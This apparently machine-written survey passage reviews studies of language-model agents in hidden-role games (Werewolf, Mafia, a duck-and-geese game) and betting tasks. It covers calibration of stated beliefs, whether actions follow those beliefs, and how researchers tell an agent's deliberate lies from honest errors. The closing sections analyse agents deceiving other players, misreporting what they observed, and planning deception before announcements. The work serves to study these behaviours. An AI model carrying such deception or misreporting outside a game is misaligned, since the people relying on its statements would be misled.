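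Other models scored higher than Flash-Lite on the same measure. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 high-confidence captures, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. When Joshi gave Gemini 3 Flash a larger output budget, it was right in 4 of 10. Only the difference between Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro is statistically clear, and eight captures are too few to tell whether Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident.

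A model can also win with a wrong belief. In one game, Flash-Lite gave two squares probabilities of 70% and 20% and gave a third square no probability. It then captured a piece on the third square for ordinary chess reasons, and that piece was the Regent. Such mismatches between belief and move were common: in 67 of the 91 captures where the model had named at least two candidates, it took a piece it had not named.

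Joshi also found that testing a model on isolated positions overstates how often it gives valid answers in real games. Flash-Lite gave a valid move and a valid probability distribution in 89.3% of its answers on isolated positions, but in 60.9% in real games. For a second model, the share fell from 53.6% to 12.4%. These figures don't measure whether the stated beliefs are accurate. But an agent that often fails to produce a valid distribution will be left with an outdated record, however accurate its valid answers are.

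Flash-Lite's rate of valid answers also fell from 85.6% in its first 25 turns of a game to 47.8% in the next 25. In ordinary chess, with the same request for probabilities but no secret transfers, the rate fell only from 85.8% to 65.7%. Game length therefore explains part of the decline, and tracking a hidden piece seems to explain the rest.

### Reacting less to new evidence

Players say nothing in Regent Chess, and the scores do not show how the model arrived at its beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, by Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, measures how beliefs change from one observation to the next. One of its games is an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, in which three players each receive one card from a deck of 20, bet for up to three rounds and compare cards. Another is The Chameleon, in which all but one of the four players know a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue,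 and then they vote on who does not know the word. The paper also uses repeated two-action games against an opponent with fixed habits.

They obtained two estimates of what a model believed about the hidden card, the chameleon or the opponent's type. For one, they asked the model. For the other, they trained a simple linear classifier to predict the right answer from the network's internal activations. They then compared the change in each estimate with the change that Bayes' rule requires:

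change in log(b(z) / b(z′)) = log(Pr(o | z) / Pr(o | z′))

Here z and z′ are two possible hidden facts, such as two different cards, and o is the new observation. In the two-action games, the researchers set the probabilities on the right themselves. In the other two games, the players were language models, so the researchers could read off how likely a player was to make the same bet or give the same clue under each possibility.

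An agent under-reacts if its stated probabilities change less than they should. In the earlier Werewolf example, one remark should raise player 1's probability from 0.2 to 0.6. An agent that makes only half that change on the log-odds scale would stop at 0.38.

In the two-action games, the internal estimates of Llama 3.1 70B at first changed by about as much as Bayes' rule requires, but later changed too little. Sobotka and colleagues saw a similar decline in the other games and models. The correlation between the actual and required changes in the internal estimates fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the two-action games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. The stated beliefs followed Bayes' rule less closely from the start, and they also got worse.

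The evidence that models anchor on early or late observations is much narrower, coming only from Llama 3.1 70B in the two-action games. After 15 rounds, the researchers could recover the opponent's first and latest actions from the network's activations more easily than those in between. How easily an action can be recovered does not show how much it affected a stated probability. The researchers did not run this test in poker or The Chameleon.

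Models under-react to some things, but in the Werewolf experiment in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, accusations easily made listeners more suspicious of the accused. On a scale from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly Werewolf), a direct accusation raised the listener's rating of the accused by an average of 0.98 if the accuser was on the village team and 0.74 if the accuser was a Werewolf. When the listener already trusted the accuser, accusations and milder expressions of suspicion together raised the rating by 0.94 for village accusers and 0.96 for Werewolf accusers.

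The paper concludes that models accept what a trusted player says without allowing for deception. But a listener that trusts two accusers equally has no reason to treat their accusations differently. Its mistake may have been to trust the Werewolf earlier, in which case overconfidence about one player leads to false beliefs about others. Larger models made better use of distrust. When a Werewolf they already suspected accused another player, their suspicion of that player fell slightly (by 0.12), whereas the smallest models' suspicion rose (by 0.30).

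### High confidence in Mafia

*MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) tracks agents' beliefs throughout seven-player games of Mafia by questioning them after every public statement. The software copies each living agent's conversation, adds a question about roles or suspicions to the copy, and stores the answer separately, so neither the question nor the answer enters the conversation the agent uses to play. The Mafia won 84 of 120 games with the questions and 89 of 120 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

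In 30 Russian-language games between DeepSeek agents, players outside the Mafia made 722 guesses about roles with a stated confidence of 80–100%. Their average confidence was 89.6%, but only 61.4% of the guesses were right. In a second DeepSeek batch, average confidence was 85.6% and 57.7% of the guesses were right. For GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, average confidence was 86.5% and 49.0% of 8,714 guesses were right.

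The agents guessed correctly 61.4% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 89.6%. If all 722 guesses had carried that average confidence, their Brier score would have been about 0.317, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always stating 50% (lower is better). Always stating 61.4% would have scored 0.237.

Agents also overestimated how much others suspected them. Karpov and colleagues call these estimates second-order beliefs, although they are first-order. Across 5,301 pairs of reports in the main batch, agents predicted 1,105 times that another player suspected them, while the other players reported suspicion 420 times, a ratio of 2.63 (95% interval 2.15 to 3.25). The ratios in the other two batches were 1.53 and 1.62.

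Part of this gap may come from how the researchers define suspicion. They count a player as suspicious of another only if it names that player as Mafia with at least 50% confidence. A player that distrusts someone but answers "Unknown" counts as neutral, so an agent that correctly detects this distrust is marked wrong. The error could still hurt a deceiving agent. If player 3 overestimates player 4's suspicion, it may make a risky claim to be the Doctor when staying quiet would have been safer.

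### Beliefs too flat to guide a choice

In the opening round of the main batch, the same agents gave "Unknown" for 91.6% of their answers about roles, and they correctly identified a Mafia member in only 13 of 842 opportunities (1.5%). In round 2 they did so in 125 of 200 (62.5%), although only 20 of the 30 games supplied answers for that round. The opening round consists of introductions, so the early answers may have been honest.

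A belief that gives every player the same probability of holding a role can be perfectly calibrated but doesn't help an agent choose a target. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) contrasts the Brier score with expected calibration error, which groups claims by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If player 4 gives each of the six others a 1/6 probability of being the Seer, one claim in six is true and the calibration error is zero. The Brier score also penalises the failure to tell the Seer from the other players, so this belief scores 0.139, which is worse than a good informed guess would score.

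A flat record of role probabilities gives a Werewolf no reason to attack one player instead of another. Small differences do not help if they are mostly noise. If player 1 has 0.18 and player 2 has 0.17, an agent that always follows the highest number will attack player 1, but it might have written the numbers the other way round a moment later. Systems such as that of Gao and colleagues, which can show role probabilities to the agent, therefore gain little from making the agent follow a flat record.

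Flat beliefs can still be useful for deciding whether to act. In the tiger game, an agent that gives each door 50% should listen again before opening one, and an uncertain Villager can vote for nobody. A confident guess may also be worse than a flat one. In hide-and-seek, GPT-5.4's reports of its opponent's beliefs scored worse than a constant 50%.

### Does the number depend on how one asks?

A defender of these models could argue that the experiments measured the effect of the prompts more than the models' beliefs. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show how much the measurement method can matter. They asked five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters questions from four datasets and recorded both the probability the model wrote down and the probability the network assigned to the words of its answer. For the second measure, they kept the answer fixed and changed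 only the text before it.

The network gave its answers an average probability of 0.149 when they followed a bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt in this way reversed which of the two measures looked better calibrated.

This result bears directly on the poker and Chameleon experiments, where the "stated" belief is the probability that the network assigned to each possible answer, such as a card number, rather than a percentage it wrote down. Sobotka and colleagues report that their findings on hidden information held when they changed the labels and order of the prompt, so it is less likely that one particular wording caused them.

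Kim and Kang held written probabilities fixed in their main test but examined them in a separate check, where they supplied the answers and asked the models only for a probability. The models' stated confidence changed with the way a correct answer was written and barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones. Kim and Kang also cite earlier studies in which written confidence varied with the prompt and the response scale. All of this concerns short factual questions, where nobody is trying to mislead the model.

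Karpov and colleagues tested whether agents in a game of Mafia answer consistently by asking for a ranking of suspects five times at each of nine saved moments. The top suspect differed in 42 of the 90 pairs of answers from the same moment. Of these disagreements, 30 came from the introductions, when agents had almost no evidence but still had to rank someone first. Another 12 came from the night phase, and none came from the three moments during discussion or voting. Agents that suspected several players about equally would produce this kind of disagreement when they had to pick one, although this is a less natural explanation for the night phase of round 2, when they had more evidence.

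Changes in prompt wording could explain a modest calibration gap, but they are less likely to explain 61 wrong guesses out of 62. An agent's software also has to use the number its own prompt produces, so a more reliable answer to a different prompt doesn't help unless the software uses that prompt. A calibration result therefore applies to a particular model, prompt and stage of a game, and designers should measure calibration in the format in which the agent will use the numbers.

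### Training models to state better probabilities

Joshi cites earlier evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, encourages overconfidence. The method trains a model to produce answers that a scoring model rates highly, and scoring models tend to give higher ratings to answers that express high confidence, whether or not the answers are good. Joshi suggests this as a possible cause of Flash-Lite's errors but did not test it.

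Researchers can instead train a model on the quality of its probabilities. Joshi describes ConfTuner, which fine-tunes a model with a version of the Brier score so that the model scores best when it reports honest probabilities. He also describes DINCO, which corrects confidence when the model answers, without retraining it. DINCO has the model generate several alternative answers and rate its confidence in each, uses those ratings to adjust for suggestibility, and combines the result with a measure of how consistently the model answers. Joshi reports that both methods improve calibration, but they come from research on question answering, not on games with hidden roles.

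The frontier models in *ConfidenceBench* could benefit from such methods. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. Several others had reasonable accuracy but scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states a matching low confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so a more capable model's stated confidence is not necessarily a better guide to when it is wrong.

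The closest evidence from a game is the hide-and-seek training by Xie and colleagues, which worked well only when the model was also given its opponent's type and settings. Werewolf makes part of this training easy because the software has a record of every role and can score each stated probability after a game. But the right probability also depends on how often and how well the other players lie. A model that learned to give Doctor claims a 60% chance of being true against one group of opponents would be overconfident against a group that lies more often.

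## Do agents act on the beliefs they report?

A well-calibrated probability helps an agent only if the agent acts on it. Belief-action consistency is the share of an agent's decisions that match its own belief state. If player 4, a Villager, votes ten times and six of those votes are for the player it considers most likely to be a Werewolf, its consistency is 60%.

The best action given a belief depends on the agent's goal, so a choice that seems to contradict a belief may just reflect a different goal. A Villager who is fairly sure that player 3 is a Werewolf should vote against player 3, but player 3's Werewolf partner, who knows this for certain, should usually vote for someone else. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* raises the same issue for diagnosis problems, where the best choice depends on how likely each outcome is and how much it matters. It tests whether a model's reported probabilities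 and its choices could both come from one rational agent.

### Harmful, justified and strategic deviations

Gao and colleagues record a deviation whenever an agent's action differs from the one its belief state recommends, and they divide deviations into three types:

- In a harmful deviation, the agent ignores a useful belief and hurts its own side. A Villager whose record gives player 3 a 0.8 probability of being a Werewolf might vote out player 5 for no clear reason.
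- In a justified override, the record is flat or incomplete and the agent relies on better evidence. Player 6 may have let slip something that only a Werewolf could know, and the record may have missed it.
- In a strategic deviation, the agent acts against its beliefs to gain an advantage, often by misleading others.

Suppose players 3 and 6 are the Werewolves, all seven players are alive, and four of them are about to vote against player 6, so player 3 cannot save its partner. If player 3 votes against somebody else, the survivors may wonder why. Voting against player 6 makes player 3 look innocent and doesn't change the outcome. Player 3's record correctly lists player 6 as an ally, so a simple consistency score would count this vote as a failure.

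Gao and colleagues propose these types for inspecting individual decisions and have not counted how many deviations fall into each, so a low consistency score alone does not show that an agent played badly.

### A record kept by a separate program

Gao and colleagues ran 1,080 games of nine-player Werewolf, all with the model deepseek-chat. Each game had three Werewolves, a Seer, a Witch, a Hunter and three Villagers. The Witch learns whom the Werewolves attacked and can save that player or poison another. A dying Hunter can sometimes shoot another player.

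For each agent, a separate program stores the probability of every role for every other player, and it revises these numbers after claims, votes, deaths and other events. It does this in log-odds, where logit(b) = log(b / (1 − b)):

logit(b′) = logit(b) + w × d × c

Here b is the old probability that a player holds a role and b′ is the new one. The weight w is the strength of that kind of evidence, d is its direction (for or against the role), and c is how credible the observer finds the source.

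Take player 4, a Villager. Three of the eight other players are Werewolves, so player 3 starts at 0.375, which is a logit of −0.51. Player 1 now claims to be the Seer and accuses player 3. The paper leaves the actual weights to a later code release, so suppose that w is 1.5, d is 1 and c is 0.8. Their product is 1.2, which raises the logit to 0.69 and the probability to 0.67. If player 4 distrusted player 1 and c were only 0.2, the probability would rise to just 0.45. (This leaves out the rescaling that makes player 3's role probabilities add up to 1.)

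Adding 1.2 to the logit multiplies the odds by 3.3. Bayes' rule would give the same result if players were 3.3 times as likely to make this accusation against a Werewolf as against anyone else. But nobody measured that ratio; Gao and colleagues set the factors by hand and describe the method as a heuristic with no guarantee of calibration. The credibility factor can also spread mistakes. If player 4 trusts player 1, who is a Werewolf, an innocent player 3 ends up at 0.67.

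### More wins with little agreement

In the main comparison, the good side won 41 of 200 games (20.5%) when no agent saw role probabilities and 78 (39%) when all of them did. Both conditions used the same 200 seeds. The good side won only with the probabilities on 58 seeds and only without them on 21 (p < 0.001). Yet the agents' actions exactly matched the record's top recommendation only about 21% of the time.

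| Who saw the role probabilities | Games | Good side's win rate | Top suspect was a Werewolf | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 0.205 | | |
| Everyone | 200 | 0.390 | 68.6% | 20.7% |
| Good side only | 150 | 0.253 | 49.3% | 37.0% |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 0.313 | 89.9% | 9.2% |
| Everyone, with a simpler update that adds to the probabilities directly | 120 | 0.333 | 66.8% | 20.1% |
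| Everyone, with advice to follow confident beliefs | 80 | 0.412 | 65.3% | 25.0% |
| Everyone, with a stronger instruction to follow beliefs | 80 | 0.362 | 68.8% | 28.0% |
| Everyone, under higher server load | 100 | 0.300 | 70.6% | 28.4% |

The 21% figure combines two different groups. A Werewolf's top suspect is usually its own partner, whom it has reason not to attack. Agreement was 9.2% when only the Werewolves saw the probabilities and 37.0% when only the good side did. At the start of a game, a random vote would match a given target 12.5% of the time, and this share rises as players die. The good side's agents therefore seem to have followed their records more often than chance.

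The agents also had little reason to follow their reported beliefs more closely. When only the good side saw the probabilities, its recorded suspicion of real Werewolves averaged only 4.3 percentage points higher than its suspicion of other players. Its top suspect was a Werewolf about half the time, compared with roughly 37.5% for a random pick.

Gao and colleagues call exact agreement a lower bound on how much the agents used their beliefs. If player 4's record assigns a probability of 0.40 to player 3 and 0.38 to player 6, and player 4 votes for player 6, the record may have narrowed the choice to those two players. The score counts this vote as a disagreement, and it also misses any effect on how cautiously agents speak. However, agreement can overstate use too, since an agent may vote for the top suspect because of an accusation it would have believed without the record. Comparing agreement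 when the beliefs are shown with agreement when they are hidden would help separate these cases, but Gao and colleagues report no agreement figure for the condition where nobody saw the beliefs.

### Why would informing the Werewolves help the village?

The good side's win rate rose from 0.205 to 0.313 when only the Werewolves saw the record, but only to 0.253 when only the good side saw it. These results don't fit the simplest explanation for the extra wins, which is that the record helps whoever reads it work out the hidden roles. If that were the reason, showing it only to the good side should have produced most of the improvement. Showing it only to the Werewolves should have hurt the good side or, since the Werewolves already know one another, made no difference.

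The difference between 0.313 and 0.253 is weak evidence on its own, since it is 47 wins against 38 in 150 games each. There was a larger gap, 0.390 against 0.300, between two sets of games in which everyone saw the probabilities and only server load differed. The rise from 0.205 to 0.313 is harder to attribute to noise, but Gao and colleagues treat the one-sided conditions as exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

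The record may distract the Werewolves. It mostly identifies their partners, whom they already know, and whenever a Werewolf followed its top suspicion, it would be attacking its own side. Gao and colleagues suggest that Werewolves would benefit more from estimates of who is the Seer, Witch or Hunter. They did not test whether distraction explains the result.

The comparison also lacks a prompt written for agents without beliefs. When no agent saw the probabilities, the prompt kept its belief-related structure and left out only the content. Those agents may have played worse because their instructions referred to missing information, in which case part of the gain came from fixing a defective prompt. Any list of suspects might also make agents more careful, whatever its numbers. Gao and colleagues propose two further conditions to test these explanations, one with a prompt that never mentions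 beliefs and another with shuffled probabilities, but they ran neither.

The Witches' behaviour provides some evidence that the probabilities affected their actions. Without the probabilities, Witches used poison in 29 of 200 games and hit their own side 22 times. With the probabilities, they used it in 11 games and hit their own side 4 times. They poisoned seven Werewolves in each condition. If the Witches had only become more cautious, they should have poisoned fewer Werewolves too. The counts are small, however, and 18 fewer mistakes could not account for all 37 extra wins even if each mistake had made the good side lose a game.

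### Telling agents to obey

Gao and colleagues tried to make the agents follow their records more closely. In 80 games they used a prompt that encouraged agents to follow beliefs they held with enough confidence, and in another 80 with the same seeds they worded this as a stronger demand. Exact agreement rose only from 25.0% to 28.0%. The good side's wins fell from 33 to 29, a drop of 5 percentage points, which is well within the margin of error of about 11 points.

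Gao and colleagues suggest that the stronger instruction had little effect because the beliefs were often too flat. They conclude that agents should follow a belief only when it is clearly stronger than the alternatives. This advice is sensible, but the experiment cannot show what would happen if agents obeyed the instruction, because agreement barely changed. In a stricter test, the software would cast the vote for the top suspect whenever the recorded belief was strong enough.

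### Betting against one's own forecast

In Gao and colleagues' games, another program supplied the role probabilities, so an agent could reject them without contradicting anything it had said. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether models act on their own forecasts in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*. *Confident at the moment of action*, the paper on Regent Chess, cites their result as the "action-belief gap".

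Pal and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probability of events in 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. In a separate prompt, they showed each model the market's probability and asked it to bet up to $100. If a model gave an event a 30% chance and the market gave it 45%, the model should have bet against it. For one of the two goals they tested, maximising the average logarithm of wealth, the share of capital to bet on Yes is:

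(p − m) / (1 − m)

Here p is the model's probability and m is the market's, with p above m. At 0.554 against 0.454, the right bet is $18.30.

Every model Pal and colleagues tested bet on the side favoured by its own forecast at most 79% of the time, whichever goal and method of eliciting beliefs they used. The GPT models often did so less than half the time. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the right amount than a bet of zero would have been.

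Difficulty with the arithmetic does not explain all of this. When Pal and colleagues offered bets on a fair coin at the wrong odds, GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount every time. Every model except Gemma 2 9B at least chose the right side.

However, the models may have changed their estimates between the two prompts. The betting prompt instructed them to form a new estimate and allowed them to reason first. A model that had first estimated 30% could have settled on 50%, above the market's 45%, and then correctly bet on Yes. A smaller move towards the market's estimate, to 40% for example, would still have favoured No.

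The betting prompt may also have pushed models towards Yes. The sample prompt for Metaculus questions includes a worked example of a bet on Yes but none of a bet on No. A bias towards Yes could explain why some models did worse than if they had chosen sides at random, and it would fit Pal and colleagues' finding that each model tended to choose the same sides under both goals. The coin test does not rule out this bias, because its prompt includes an example of each bet.

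Pal and colleagues also found little sign that better-calibrated models bet more consistently. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between calibration and the consistency of bets ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, depending on the goal and how they measured beliefs. Seven models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the result gives no reason to assume that improving an agent's calibration will make its choices more consistent.

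A similar problem appears when models can decline to answer. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses four, a model should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models keep answering even when the penalties are high, and so lose far more than they would by abstaining whenever their stated confidence was too low. Their stated confidence was useful, but they mostly failed to apply it when deciding whether to answer.

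### Good information, poor choices

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* measures how much models lose by choosing badly. In repeated two-action games, the researchers read a model's belief about its opponent from its internal activations, then calculated the best reply to that belief. This reply had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play. The best reply to its internal belief would have achieved 96.2% of the remaining improvement. The same pattern held for the beliefs that models stated.

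Part of this loss is unrelated to beliefs about the opponent. The researchers drew the payoffs at random from a single range. If the model's four payoffs are independent, in half of all games one action gives it a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. A model that does not choose that action has failed to use the payoff table, and a better opponent model would not help it.

The letters used to label the actions also affected the choices. Llama often gave the best reply a probability above 0.9 when it was action A, but a much lower probability when it was action B. Swapping the labels showed that the preference followed the letter A, whichever action came first. Writing the internal belief into the prompt reduced this bias and strongly affected what the models did, but did not consistently improve their payoffs.

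Sobotka and colleagues also altered a model's internal activations to push it towards a different belief about its opponent. In about 70% of trials in the two-action games, the model's choices moved closer to those it made when that belief was true, compared with 50% expected by chance. The result was around chance for gpt-oss 20B in poker and for the models in The Chameleon, although the method of identifying the relevant activations was weaker in The Chameleon. Beliefs about an opponent can therefore influence a move, but not reliably.

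The main models in these experiments were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the researchers prompted them to answer with a single letter in the two-action games. With GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely disappeared in two-action games but reappeared when the researchers added a third action.

### When reasoning connects belief to action

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* gives a more favourable picture. It studies DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which writes out its reasoning before it moves, in 250 games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each of 30 rounds, the players choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher payoff in that round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The model faces one of five fixed strategies and sees only the last ten rounds.

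The researchers split each piece of reasoning into sentences. After each sentence, they asked the model in a separate query which strategy the opponent was using and whether the model itself would cooperate or defect. The model's belief about the opponent's strategy settled at a median of 40% of the way through the reasoning when the opponent always cooperated, and 88% when the opponent played tit-for-tat. Its choice of action settled only at 98%. For all five opponents, changes in belief predicted later changes in action better than the reverse.

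Reasoning can predict a change without causing it, especially since reasoning naturally ends with a decision. The researchers also deleted individual sentences and measured how this affected what the model was likely to write next. In one game, removing the sentence about the opponent's repeated cooperation changed the model's predictions for later sentences, including those that stated a conclusion about the opponent's strategy. This is better evidence that the written reasoning contributed to the decision, though the example covers only one round.

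The model played badly when it acted on a wrong belief. Against tit-for-tat, it does best by cooperating. But after several rounds in which both sides defected, it increasingly identified its opponent as one that always defects, and its probability of defecting rose above one half. Defecting is the best reply to an opponent that always defects, so the model's actions were consistent with its mistaken belief. In 94.6% of the rounds against tit-for-tat that ended with the wrong identification, the model had made the right one earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it.

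A wrong belief can be reasonable, since ten rounds of mutual defection look the same against either opponent. An agent can also do well without an accurate opponent model if its default action happens to suit the game. Against an opponent that chose at random, the model identified the strategy correctly only 26% of the time, but gave the best action an average probability of 0.87, because the best action was to defect and the model tended to defect when it was unsure.

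### What could reconcile these results?

The studies differ in how directly the measured belief is connected to the action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers read the belief from the same reasoning that produced the move. Pal and colleagues took it from a separate prompt, and Gao and colleagues compared an agent's vote with numbers from another program. Beliefs and actions may agree less in the betting and Werewolf experiments partly because the measured belief was not the one the agent held when it acted.

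*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. The study let a model begin reasoning, split the conversation into several copies, and compared the beliefs that the copies reported. Beliefs changed meaningfully as the model reasoned, so a probability that a model states before it starts thinking may be out of date by the time it acts. Contradictions between stated probabilities and choices, such as giving an event a 60% chance but refusing a bet on it at 2:1 odds, were much rarer in the most capable models. Results from GPT-4o may therefore exaggerate the problem in newer models.

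Whether agents act on a belief also depends on how strong it is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the link between belief and action was strongest for the two opponents that were easiest to identify. In Werewolf, the good side's records hardly distinguished Werewolves from other players, so the good side had less to act on.

How hard it is to act on a belief depends on the game. In hide-and-seek, GPT-5.4 usually chose well once Xie and colleagues told it what its opponent expected, because it only had to pick the other action. With a random payoff table, the model must also compare expected payoffs, and in Werewolf it must consider how its vote will look to the other players.

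These differences make it plausible that models often act on conclusions they reach while deciding, but are less reliable at using a number that comes from elsewhere. Testing this requires changing a belief and checking whether the action changes with it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) does this in a simple grid world by editing an agent's written reasoning or its internal activations. In Werewolf, a researcher could stop a game just before player 4 votes, swap the probabilities for players 3 and 5 in its record, and run the vote many times with each version of the record. If the swap moved player 4's votes from one of these players to the other, the record would have affected its decision, even if player 4 rarely voted for the top suspect.

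## When does the message fail to match the belief behind it?

A vote or statement that contradicts an agent's beliefs may be a mistake or a tactic. Statements are harder to judge because a Werewolf has to say things it does not believe. A program that treated every difference between belief and message as an error would flag every good lie, but not a Werewolf's admission of its role.

### Telling a lie from a mistake

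The table uses the earlier seven-player game, in which players 3 and 6 are the Werewolves, player 4 is a Villager, and the Werewolves' attack on player 0 has failed. Each row is based on a separate assumption about what the speaker believes and plans.

| Case | Belief and plan | Message | Records needed to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended lie | Player 3 knows it is a Werewolf and plans to claim to be the Doctor | "I am the Doctor and I protected player 0" | Belief state, plan |
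| Slip | Player 3 has the same belief and the same plan | "I am the Seer" | Plan |
| Honest error | Player 4 believes player 3's Doctor claim and plans to share what it believes | "Player 3 is the Doctor" | True roles, observation log, belief state |
| Accidental truth | Player 3 believes player 1 is the Seer and plans to deny it, but player 1 is a Villager | "Player 1 is not the Seer" | True roles, belief state, plan |
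| Lie that contradicts an earlier lie | On day two, player 3 plans to avoid attention and has no note of its Doctor claim | "I am a Villager, so I learned nothing last night" | Earlier messages |
| Lie that ignores the listener | Player 3 believes that player 5 knows the Doctor claim is false and can still speak, but makes the claim anyway | "I am the Doctor" | Beliefs about player 5, plan |

Checking each message against the speaker's belief state, not just the true roles, corrects the verdict in two of these cases. A fact-checker who knew only the true roles would accuse player 4, who is sincere, and clear player 3, who was trying to deceive but happened to be right about player 1.

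The observation log shows whether player 4 had a reason for its error. If player 3 never claimed to be the Doctor, player 4 hallucinated the belief, and the fault is in its record rather than in what it said. Player 3's lie on day two may fit its current plan perfectly, so someone has to compare it with the messages from day one to catch it.

How to interpret the last row depends on the reasoning in the plan. If player 3 expects the others to vote it out anyway, it loses little by making a claim that player 5 can contradict. The claim looks like a gamble if the plan mentions this risk, and like an oversight if the plan doesn't mention player 5.

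Some deceptive messages contain nothing false. Saad and colleagues generate Avalon discussions by combining four types of message (transparent, framing, careless-to-truth and counterfactual) with four attitudes that range from cooperative to adversarial. Their software assigns each speaker a tactic before a language model writes the dialogue. An evil player might receive "aggressive misdirection", which is counterfactual and adversarial. Researchers then know the intention behind a line without asking the speaker, although the model may write a line that doesn't carry it out. The careless-to-truth type also allows for a speaker that has no belief either way about what it says, so its message is neither a lie nor a mistake.

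### Asking the speaker

The simplest way to find out whether a statement was a lie is to ask the agent that made it, as *WOLF* does in 100 eight-player games of Werewolf. After each public statement, the speaker privately reports whether the statement was deceptive, how sure it is, and whether it deceived by omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. The other players judge the same statement. This measures how often agents deceive separately from how well they detect deception, whereas a win rate combines the two.

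The speakers' answers are hard to trust. Villagers have no secret role to protect, yet they labelled 107 of their 150 statements deceptive (71%), nearly the same rate as Werewolves, who labelled 56 of 74 (76%). *WOLF* explains that Villagers were admitting to hedging and cautious omissions. But Villagers in Mittal's games, which use the same software, rarely called their own statements deceptive. The label therefore seems to depend heavily on the model, the prompt or both.

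This weakness also affects the detection scores, because a listener counts as correct only if its judgement matches the speaker's own label. A listener that rightly trusts a cautious Villager may be marked as having missed a lie. By the paper's counts, speakers labelled 1,228 of the 1,711 judged statements deceptive. A listener that called everything a lie would have scored 72%, while the actual listeners scored 57%.

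The paper reports that listeners were 52% accurate, which does not follow from those counts. Its abstract also reports 7,320 statements and deception on 31% of Werewolves' turns, but its table of roles covers 324 statements, and the Werewolves label three quarters of their own statements there as deceptive. The 31% and 52% that *Confident at the moment of action* repeats are therefore poor evidence of how often models lie or how well they spot lies.

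Even consistent labels would leave some cases unclear. The speaker labels its statement after making it, so a model that made a mistake can invent a strategic reason for what it said. A speaker with a false belief will also sincerely label its false statement honest.

### Checking statements against the log

Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *QUACK*, check statements against what the speaker did and saw instead of relying on self-reports. In their game, which resembles *Among Us*, five Geese carry out tasks on a ten-room map while one Duck tries to kill them without being caught. Agents see only nearby players and keep a memory of the rooms they visited and the players they met. When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the survivors talk and vote.

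GPT-5.5 breaks each speech into separate claims, such as "I was in Medbay" or "I saw Diana in Security". A conventional program then compares each claim with the game's log. A human reviewer checked 200 claims and found both the extraction and the verdict correct for 199 of them.

Yuan and colleagues ran 270 games with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. On average, 76.8% of the Geese's checkable claims were true, compared with 62.6% of the Duck's. Geese have reason to give the others accurate information, but 15.1% of their claims about where players had been or whom they had seen were wrong. One Goose said it had seen Diana alive in Security and watched her leave for Weapons, but she was already dead at the time.

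The Ducks made the same kind of false claim. One said it had passed Eve alive in Security, although she was dead, and asked why it would admit to being there if it had killed her.

Yuan and colleagues classify the Goose's claim as a hallucination and the Duck's as deception. The log shows that both claims were false, but not what either speaker believed. Ducks have the same imperfect memories as Geese, so some of their apparent lies are probably honest errors. Yuan and colleagues report that 22.1% of the Duck's claims were false, but subtracting the Geese's 15.1% would not give the share of deliberate lies, because the two figures cover different kinds of claims. The Geese's figure covers only locations and sightings and includes claims that put the right event in the wrong room, whereas the Duck's covers every checkable claim but leaves out such errors.

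The method can also miss skilful deception. Yuan and colleagues conclude that Ducks lie crudely, because only 1.3% of their deceptive claims were near misses rather than plain falsehoods. But they count a claim as a near miss only if it is about duration, such as "I was there the whole time", and was true only briefly. The Ducks' instructions told them to mix real information with strategic omissions. If a Duck truthfully lists four rooms it visited and leaves out the one where it killed someone, all four claims count as true.

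The "unsupported accusations" category has a similar problem. It makes up 11.5% of the Geese's accusations and covers cases where the accuser had observed nothing relevant first-hand and nobody had named the suspect earlier in the meeting. In Yuan and colleagues' example, a Goose that had seen no one suspects Bob because of his "route and timing". Bob's own account of his route could be reasonable grounds for suspicion, even though nobody had accused him yet.

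The error rates also depend on which model extracts the claims. When Claude Opus 4.7 processed the same 30 games between GPT-5.5 agents, the Geese's rate of false locations and sightings rose from 12.4% to 21.4%, and the Duck's rate of false claims rose from 20.5% to 30.0%. The Geese's 9-point rise is larger than the gap between any two of the three models that played Geese, whose error rates ranged from 11.5% to 17.3%. The study is good evidence that agents often misreport what they saw, but weak evidence about which model misreports most often.

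### Comparing the announcement with the plan

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, have agents write down their plans before they speak, in six games with no hidden roles. In every round, five agents plan privately, announce in turn what they will do, and then choose their real actions after seeing all the announcements. Comparing the three steps gives four patterns:

| Plan and announcement | Announcement and action | Label |
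|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Fully honest |
| Different | Same | Planned to lie but followed the announcement |
| Same | Different | Impulsive deviation |
| Different | Different | Premeditated deception |

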